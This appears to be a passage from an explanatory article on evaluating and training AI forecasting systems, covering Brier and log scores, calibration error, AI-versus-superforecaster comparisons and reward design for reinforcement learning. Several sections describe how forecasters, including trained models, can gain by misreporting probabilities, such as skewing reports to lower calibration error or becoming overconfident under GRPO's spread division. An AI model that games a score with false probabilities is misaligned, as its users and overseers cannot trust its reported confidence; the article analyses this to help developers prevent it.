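| Skipping questions | Never helps, because a gap counts as 0.5 | Not an option | Counts as 0: hurts strong bots, helps weak ones |
| Copying market prices | Beat about three quarters of entries on market questions in August 2026 | Matches the market's Brier score but earns no return | Gains points if the price beats the average bot |
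| Answering only easy questions | Gains little after the adjustment | Not an option | Gains little, because the other bots do well too |
| Links between questions | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored, only down-weighted |

### Rare events barely count in an average Brier score

Benchmarks mix questions like "Who will win the election?" with questions about events that almost never happen. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, 50 about events with a 50% chance and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who always reports these base rates has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first kind and 0.0475 on the second.

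One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but reports 50% on all other questions. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports base rates throughout | 0.149 | −0.446 |
| Perfect on rare events only | 0.125 | −0.347 |
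| Better on 50/50 events only | 0.099 | −0.338 |

Perfect foresight of the rare events improves the average Brier score by 0.024, half as much as a partial improvement on the other questions. No larger gain is possible, because the score on the rare events starts at 0.0475 and can't fall below 0. The log-score column is based on the assumption that the second forecaster says 82% or 18% on each 50/50 question and is right about those chances. Under the log score, the two skills are worth nearly the same.

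The Brier and log scores differ more when probabilities are very small. Reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.00008, while reporting 60% when the truth is 50% worsens it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. The second error worsens the expected log score by only three times as much as the first. An organiser who cares about pandemics or wars should use the log score or report results for questions about rare events separately.

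Wrong answers in the benchmark limit this remedy. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI system with web search resolves the questions. Suppose 2% of resolutions are wrong. The benchmark will then record events with a true chance of 0.1% as happening about 2.1% of the time, so reporting 2.1% gives the best expected score. Reporting the true 0.1% lowers the expected log score by about 0.04 per question.

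### The next pope and perfect calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. The usual test is to group the forecasts by stated probability and compare the probability in each group with how often its events happened. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, with each group weighted by its number of questions.

In another example from Paleka and colleagues, a benchmark asks of each of the 100 cardinals eligible to become pope, "Will this cardinal become pope?" A forecaster who knows nothing and says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, because one event in 100 happens.

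A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and divides the other 50% among the remaining 95 candidates, at about 0.53% each. (Paleka and colleagues use 0.5%, which makes the total 97.5%.) One of the front-runners becomes pope. The 10% group then has a success rate of one in five, or 20%, which is a gap of 10 points, and the other group has no successes, which is a gap of 0.53 points. Averaged over all 100 questions, the calibration error is 1 point.

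| | Calibration error | Brier score, summed over 100 questions | Log score, if treated as one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0.99 | −4.61 |
| Five front-runners at 10% | 1 point | 0.85 | −2.30 |

By the calibration error alone, the better forecast looks worse. Both proper scores put them in the right order.

If an outsider had won, the 10% group would have had no successes and the calibration error would still have been exactly 1 point, so the error was not due to luck. Even if the better-informed forecaster's numbers are the true probabilities, reporting them honestly gives a calibration error of 1 point whoever wins, while falsely reporting 1% for everyone always gives an error of zero.

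### Misreporting to look calibrated

The same thing can happen when questions are independent. Suppose a forecaster knows that 50 events each have a 40% chance and another 50 each have a 60% chance. If the forecaster reports those probabilities, the share of events that happen in each group will differ from the stated probability by about 5.5 percentage points on average, purely by chance. If the forecaster instead says 50% for all 100, they form one group, and the average difference is only about 3.9 points. The false report has a lower expected calibration error but a worse expected Brier score, 0.25 instead of 0.24.

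Forecasters who see results as they go can do better still. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 50% on 100 coin flips and 56 come up heads, a gap of 6 percentage points. The forecaster knows that the events in the next 12 questions won't happen, but reports 50% on those too. The group now has 112 questions and 56 successes, so its calibration error falls to zero. The 12 false forecasts worsen the summed Brier score by 3 points.

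Calibration error is therefore a poor basis for a ranking or a prize. It can still help diagnose problems, such as 90% forecasts that come true 70% of the time, when the forecaster has no reason to manipulate it. A low calibration error is weak evidence of skill when a model can see market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* lists small calibration errors among the models' strengths, but a model could do about as well by repeating prices that are already well calibrated.

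Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, and then measuring how much information a system has beyond what the market price reflects, for example by its profits.

### How AI compares with skilled people

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on the kinds of question these benchmarks ask. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and predicted parity in November 2026.

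In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

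The human forecasts in this comparison come from thirty-nine superforecasters, who made one set in July 2024. The difficulty adjustment has to link these forecasts to those of models that answered different questions up to two years later, and FRI acknowledges that it becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss and revise them in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, because matching individuals who work alone doesn't show that a model would match a team. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

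FutureEval uses fresh human forecasts each season, so its comparison doesn't have this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means equal:

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
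| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what actually happened than the bots did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1%. The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so it isn't evidence that either side is better. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The large improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026.

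The professionals still do slightly better in some ways. In spring they beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average was close because the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did better on numerical questions (+3.47) and worse on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02), though there were few questions of each type. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring.

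The result also depends on which bots make up the team. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Adding weak forecasters to an average makes it worse. A benchmark that reported only the average bot's score would not have shown how good the best ones were.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, on 20 August 2026. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

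### Conditional questions

None of these results shows how well AI makes conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Companies including FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already sell such forecasts. Alexander, who spoke to FRI researchers in November 2026, reports that FRI tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier and that the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The models did not seem to fully understand the conditional questions.

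Models have improved a lot since then. The researchers expected the models' conditional forecasting to improve gradually too. They wouldn't guess whether it was now better than an average smart person's, but thought it was still worse than top superforecasters'. FRI is preparing a benchmark for conditional questions and expected results within a few months. This benchmark is separate from the changes announced for ForecastBench in autumn 2026: the new superforecaster round, updated dataset questions and questions that ask for ranges of numbers.

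FRI is also testing forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. The researchers can load a saved position and replay it as often as they like, whereas a scorer in the real world sees only one outcome. After 1,000 replays, they would know the true chance of an outcome to within about 3 percentage points and could compare a forecast directly with that number.

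They can also load the same position, change one decision, such as whether to declare war, and replay both versions. The difference between the results is the effect of that decision, which an ordinary conditional forecast doesn't isolate. This could show whether a model can tell causes from correlations, though a model that can do so in a game with fixed rules may still fail with elections or economies.

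## Choosing the reward when training an AI forecaster

Developers can use resolved questions to train a model as well as to rank it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a program assigns that answer a reward, and the training software makes similar answers more or less likely. If the reward is a proper score, the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting honest probabilities. Training can still produce dishonest probabilities, because some software alters the scores before using them and each event has only one observed outcome.

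### Scoring several answers to one question

A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, say eight, and ends each answer with a probability. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The software scores each answer against the outcome and subtracts the group's average score. It then trains the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, with a stronger adjustment the further a score is from the average.

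Subtracting the average keeps the honest report best, for the same reason that subtracting rivals' scores does in a contest. Each answer makes up part of the average, but that only weakens the push. With G answers, the expected push on one of them is

(1 − 1/G) × (expected score of this answer − average expected score of the model's answers)

With eight answers, the first factor is 7/8, so the answer with the best expected score still gets the strongest push. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) proves this for yes-or-no questions, and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to questions with several possible answers.

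### Dividing by the spread

Standard GRPO then divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes the training updates more similar in size across questions. This is harmless on a maths problem, where the right answer is fixed and the division only rescales the updates. But a forecasting question could have gone either way, and the scores are more spread out for one outcome than for the other, so the division rescales the updates by a different amount depending on the outcome.

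Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model gives two answers, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 0.7, average subtracted | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Answer 0.9, average subtracted | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Answer 0.7, also divided by the spread | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Answer 0.9, also divided by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

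After the division, the exaggerated answer gains instead of the honest one, because being right 70% of the time now counts for more than being badly wrong 30% of the time.

The same thing happens in larger groups. Let p be the group's average forecast, d the distance of one answer above that average, and x the outcome. If the answers are close together, the answer's Brier reward exceeds the group's average by about

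2(x − p)d

The spread of the rewards is therefore about 2|x − p| times s, the spread of the forecasts. Dividing one by the other cancels 2|x − p| and leaves d/s if the event happens and −d/s if it doesn't. Each outcome now pushes equally hard, however surprising it was. If the event's true chance is q, the expected pushes are:

- without the division: 2(q − p)d
- with the division: (2q − 1)d/s

The first expression is zero when the forecast p equals the true chance q, so training settles there. The second has the same sign for every p, so forecasts drift to 1 if q is above one half and to 0 if it is below. Its factor 2q − 1 is also the slope of the expected linear score, which is improper, so the division makes the Brier score improper too.

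Switching to the log score doesn't help. Its rewards change by d/p if the event happens and by −d/(1 − p) if it doesn't, and the division cancels those factors too.

Ye and colleagues describe the flaw as a moving target, because the divided rewards push the model towards a false probability that depends on its current forecasts. When the model's answers to a yes-or-no question are close together, the target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true chance is 70%, a model that forecasts 50% moves towards 70%. When its forecast reaches 70%, the target rises to 84%, and at 84% it rises to 93%.

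With three or more possible answers, the distortion can go in other directions. Suppose three candidates have 50%, 30% and 20% chances of winning, and the model's scores vary twice as much when the first wins as when either of the others does. Halving the first candidate's weight turns the target into 33%, 40% and 27%, so the model learns to favour the second candidate even though the first is more likely to win.

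### What the division does in practice

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated data. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, with a different chance of a yes for each category. They then trained a tiny model that could only pick a probability from 1% to 99%, using the log score as the reward. With standard GRPO, the model ended up predicting 1% for every category with a chance below one half and 99% for the rest.

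They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on laboratory results to predict whether turning down one gene in human cells would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. They also tried two related methods that don't divide by the spread. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction of it, and RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other answers.

| Method | Calibration error, simulated questions | Calibration error, gene experiments |
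|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |

A developer who tracked only accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, would have missed the problem. All four methods scored about 75% on the simulated questions and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments.

The division also worsens forecasts of news events. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search dated news articles and forecast questions from the betting site Polymarket. They ran GRPO with and without the division, under both a Brier and a log reward. With either reward, the division made the Brier and log scores steadily worse during training, though the model's top choice was right about as often. Most of the decline came from overconfident probabilities.

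A developer can also avoid the problem by not using sampled answers. Yuan and colleagues, whose trained model repaired GPT-5.1's forecasts, read the forecast from the probabilities the model gives to the words "yes" and "no". They could then train the model directly to lower its Brier score. This works for a model that answers immediately but is harder with one that writes out long reasoning first.

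### Five proper rules compared

After removing the division, the developer still has to choose a scoring rule. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the reward. They wrote 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news published between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The model answered each training question eight times, and the software subtracted the average reward from each answer's reward without dividing.

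All five rules are strictly proper, but they differ in how much they penalize misreporting at different probabilities. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a small misreport is the same at 10% as at 50%. The second column below gives the ratio of those two penalties for each rule. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The two beta scores come from a family that lets the designer choose where errors matter most.

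| Reward | Cost of a small misreport at 10%, compared with 50% | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Log | 2.8 | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 |
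| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 |

Training with any of the rewards improved on the untrained model. The Brier reward improved the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.031 (95% interval). Beta(8,8) did worst, as expected from the second column. It gives a model almost no incentive to distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% chance, and only 27% of the training events happened, so many good forecasts are low. Strict properness guarantees that honest reports earn the highest expected reward, but the advantage may be too small for a model to learn from.

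The gaps among the other four rules are too small to pick a winner. The Brier reward beat the log reward by 0.0005 on the Brier score. Turtel and colleagues ran most of the comparison with one training run per rule, but they repeated the Brier and log runs three times with different random starting points:

| Reward | Brier score in each run | Average | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
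| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 | 0.066 |

The order reversed, and the three Brier runs differ by up to 0.0047, about nine times the original gap. The log reward's better calibration looks more reliable, though one of its three runs had a calibration error of 0.063, no better than a typical Brier run. The ranking also depends on how the test counts answers. If each model gives only one answer per question, Beta(2,8) has the best Brier score of the five.

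One difference persisted across the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split forecast errors into bias, noise (random variation unrelated to the outcome) and lack of information. Training with the Brier reward gave forecasts with more information, and training with the log reward gave forecasts with less noise. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model by 0.0038 and the log-trained one by 0.0026. That suggests a Brier reward for developers who will combine many answers and a log reward for those who will use only one. Some of the extra information may come from longer reasoning, since the Brier-trained model's answers averaged 1,089 tokens (words or parts of words) and the log-trained model's averaged 454.

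### Clipping and other small print

A log score of minus infinity would wreck a training run, so developers limit how low the score can go, and the method they choose affects the incentive to forecast honestly. Turtel and colleagues changed any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%, and any forecast above 99.9% to 99.9%, before scoring it. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.01% chance then gets the same score for reporting anything from 0 to 0.1%. The rule is still proper, but it no longer rewards distinguishing very rare events from each other.

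Ye and colleagues analyse a different limit, which raises the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.1% if it was lower and leaves the rest of the forecast unchanged. This makes the log score improper. Suppose a question has 50 long shots, each with a 0.05% chance. A model that gives them all zero, and shares the 2.5% among the serious candidates, gets the same score as an honest model if a long shot wins and a better score otherwise, so its expected score is about 0.025 higher. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no limit, in their main experiments.

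The five-rule experiment therefore provides little evidence about probabilities below 0.1%, where the log score differs most from the others. A developer who wants good forecasts of rare disasters needs a much lower limit and many more questions about rare events.

If answers without a readable probability scored 0, the best possible log score, the model would learn to leave the probability out. Turtel and colleagues gave such answers −8, which is lower than the −6.9 that the worst valid forecast gets.

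Turtel and colleagues also left out a common penalty for drifting away from the original model, because it changes which forecast is best to report. Yuan and colleagues kept a similar penalty, which adds the squared distance from the original forecast to the loss. If the original forecast was 60% and the evidence supports 80%, the best forecast to report under their weights, with groups of about seven questions, is about 77%. This pull toward the original forecast may be worth having when training data are scarce and noisy, but the developer should know about it.

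### History happens only once

A proper score rewards the true probability on average over many possible histories, but training data come from only one. Suppose that in September 2024 a developer collects 100 questions about policies for 2025. Each has an 80% chance of resolving yes if the Republicans win the presidency and a 20% chance if the Democrats do. The election is a toss-up, so the honest forecast is 50% on every question.

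By the time the developer trains the model, the Republicans have won and about 80 of the 100 questions have resolved yes. The model's average Brier score is 0.25 if it forecasts 50% on every question and 0.16 if it forecasts 80%, so training teaches it to forecast 80%. If it does the same before another toss-up election, its expected Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50%. Like a forecaster who tops a leaderboard by betting on a shared cause, the model has been rewarded for matching one outcome. It has learned who won in 2024 but nothing about how likely that was, and training on another thousand questions about 2025 would only reinforce this.

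Paleka and colleagues point out a related leak. After a model has trained on one event, its next forecast no longer relies only on information available at the original date. A model that has learned who won an election can use that to "predict" who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order avoids this, but the model then trains only on short-range forecasts, because it has already trained on the events just before each question. Going through the same questions many times is worse, because a model that has memorized an outcome gets its best score by reporting 0 or 1.

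The reward can distort a model's reasoning as well as its probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction (2026)*, a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise it. If one of eight answers gives a 95% probability for a poor reason and the event happens, training reinforces the poor reason along with the probability.

Even when questions share no causes, single outcomes are a noisy training signal. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and two forecasts put it at 0.5 and 0.6. The 0.5 forecast has a better expected Brier score by 0.01, but on any one question it wins by 0.11 or loses by 0.09. Its average lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions.

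Levy's 2025 Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured this noise by training small models on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model got a reward for being close to the right answer, and it answered correctly about 75% of the time. A second got a reward for being close to either 0 or 100, drawn at random with the right answer as the percentage chance of 100. It answered correctly about 65% of the time. A third, which got a reward only for using the correct format, managed about 67.5%, so the random outcomes taught the second model nothing useful on average. In a separate attempt to train on resolved forecasting questions, Levy's models ended up answering 50% to everything. In a 2026 note, Levy regrets having divided by the spread, which weakens these results. But the division usually pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it doesn't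 easily explain why the models settled there.

### Using market prices or more dates

Levy's solution was to replace outcomes with market prices. A price from September 2024 reflects both possible election results, so a model that learns to match it learns the odds at the time. The target is also a single fixed number, like the answer to a maths problem, so dividing by the spread does no harm. Levy trained three sizes of the Qwen model on the prices of the 512 busiest Polymarket markets. The smallest improved its average log score against those prices from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62.

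Those scores measure closeness to the market. A model trained on them can learn to beat the market only by accident, and it will copy any errors in the market's forecasts. This training suits a developer who wants calibrated forecasts on questions that have no market, if skill carries over from questions that do.

Another option is to train on each outcome more than once. Ye and colleagues had their model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, giving 3,965 forecasting tasks, and scored every forecast against the eventual result. The reward stays proper because the honest forecast on each date is still the best one for the information available then. The Brier score, which here runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), was 0.731 for the untrained model, 0.668 after training on one date per event, and 0.626 after training on several. The extra dates helped most on forecasts made more than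 two weeks ahead.

Most of the improvement came from better probabilities, and a smaller part from better research. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. When the forecasting model stayed the same, switching from the untrained model's articles to the trained model's improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

Extra dates give the model more practice at reading evidence, but they don't add new elections. The only full remedy is to train on periods with different shared causes and to test on later ones. Ye and colleagues trained on forecasts made up to February 2026 and tested on March to May. Yuan and colleagues tested only on questions that appeared after their base model's release. The 8,041 questions in the five-rule experiment all came from the same year and a half of news, so some training and test questions may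 share a cause, such as the policies of one American government. That could make all five rewards look better than they would in a new period.

### Rewards for whole sets of questions

A joint log score rewards a model for learning how questions are linked, because it depends on the probability the model gave to the whole combination of outcomes. If each question is scored separately, two forecasts that give the same probability for each question always get the same reward, even if they link the questions differently.

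A joint reward also weakens the incentive to learn the result of a shared cause. In the example of the 100 policy questions, if the Republicans win and each question gets a separate log score, a model that says 80% throughout has an expected total 19.3 points higher than one that says 50%. If the model instead submits a joint forecast that gives each party a 50% chance of winning, with the right policy forecasts for each election result, being certain of the Republican win would have gained it only ln 2, or 0.69 points, over the whole set. Training on that set still pushes the model towards certainty about the election, but much more weakly.

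A chain of conditional probabilities starting with the election is enough to calculate this reward. Either the questions have to be in the same prompt, or the software has to collect the separate answers and score them together.

### Bonuses for coherence

A developer can also reward a model for not contradicting itself. Andrews and Sarkar suggest penalizing a whole set of forecasts by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a Dutch book against them. This penalty can be calculated without knowing any outcomes, so it works on questions that won't resolve for decades. Andrews adds that the model should play the same role throughout each set, since answers given as different characters needn't agree.

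If you add a penalty for contradictory forecasts to a strictly proper score, honest reporting is still the best strategy. True probabilities already have the best expected score, and they incur no penalty because they never contradict each other. The penalty can't replace the score, because coherent forecasts can still be useless.

Yuan and colleagues gave their coherence penalty about a third of the total weight. For an event and its opposite, or a full set of alternatives, the penalty was the squared difference between the sum of the probabilities and 1. For a ladder of easier and harder versions of one question, it was the amount by which any harder version's probability exceeded that of the next easier one. The penalty removed many more contradictions but didn't improve accuracy, so a developer should add it to get usable sets of forecasts but shouldn't expect better individual ones.

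Training on outcomes alone removes some contradictions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's average guaranteed loss across ten logical checks fell by 15% after training with no coherence reward. The loss fell by 67% on checks where one event implies another, but rose on checks of an event and its opposite. A penalty for incoherent forecasts on those pairs would target this weakness and take little compute.

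### Weather models trained on joint scores

The clearest evidence on joint rewards comes from weather forecasting, which also has far more history to learn from. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, trained versions of a global AI weather model on records from 1979 to 2020 and tested them on 2022. Each model produced eight scenarios. One version learned from a separate score at each point on the map, another from the energy score of the whole map, and a third from energy scores of small neighbourhoods plus a lightly weighted score for the whole map.

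The three versions had almost the same skill outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did best and the whole-map version was slightly worse than the other two. The order stayed the same when Lang and colleagues judged the forecasts by energy scores. Training on a strictly proper score for the whole map therefore did not produce the best forecasts, probably because errors in how nearby places relate to each other barely change a score that covers the whole planet.

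A second set of experiments, with twelve smaller models, tested whether the forecast maps looked like real weather. Both the point-by-point score and the whole-map energy score left fine detail poorly controlled. Scoring large and small patterns separately made the maps much more realistic. The weight on each size of pattern mattered at least as much as the choice of score. These tests used low resolution and shortened training, so the differences might be smaller with larger models.

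They also avoided the fully "fair" score for small sets of scenarios. If seven of eight scenarios match the outcome exactly, the fair score is perfect wherever the eighth lies, so training does not push the eighth toward a sensible value. Their point-by-point version used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary score, which fixes this but adds a small bias.

Raeth and Ludwig found that including a joint score in a narrower reward can keep forecasts useful for other purposes. In a simulated task where one range of outcomes caused large losses, a model trained only on the energy score, a joint score, gave that range too little probability. Adding a penalty for losses from acting on the forecast corrected this. When they trained on the penalty alone, the model still chose good actions, but its forecasts became useless for anything else.

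### Contest-style rewards to avoid

Rewarding only the best answer in a group teaches the model to exaggerate, just as a single prize encourages contestants to exaggerate. Dividing rewards by their spread creates the same incentive when the group has two answers, because the better one gets +1 and the other gets −1.

Training a model to imitate whichever of its forecasts scored best also pushes it toward extreme forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The highest forecast scores best when the event happens and the lowest when it doesn't, so the developer keeps the highest 70% of the time and the lowest 30% of the time. After many rounds, the model may report 1 on 70% of its attempts and 0 on the rest. Its expected Brier score is then 0.42, twice as bad as the 0.21 it would get by always reporting 0.7.

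A developer can safely compare the model with a betting market by subtracting the market's score from the model's. In group training, this subtraction has no effect because it shifts the scores of all eight answers by the same amount. Dividing by the market's score is improper. If the market's probability and the model's belief are both 80%, division multiplies the model's error by 25 when the event happens and by about 1.6 when it doesn't, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting 98%.

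Rewarding a forecaster for being on the right side of 50% or of a market price, for passing a fixed score, or for having a low calibration error encourages the same false reports in training as it does in contests and benchmarks.

### Checklist

- Subtract the group's average score. Check the software's settings to make sure that it doesn't also divide by the standard deviation.
- Use the Brier or log score, and compare at least three training runs of each before preferring one.
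- If the log score needs a limit, apply it to the whole forecast, and set it well below the smallest probability that matters.
- Make an unreadable answer score no better than the worst valid forecast.
- Count the shared causes in the training questions, and add new periods before adding more questions about the same one.
- Test on questions that opened after the last training outcome.
- Ask linked questions together and reward the joint log score when the model can give a chain of conditional probabilities.
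- Add coherence or decision rewards to a strictly proper score, never in place of one.
- Track the Brier score, log score and calibration error throughout training, because accuracy can stay flat while the probabilities get worse.
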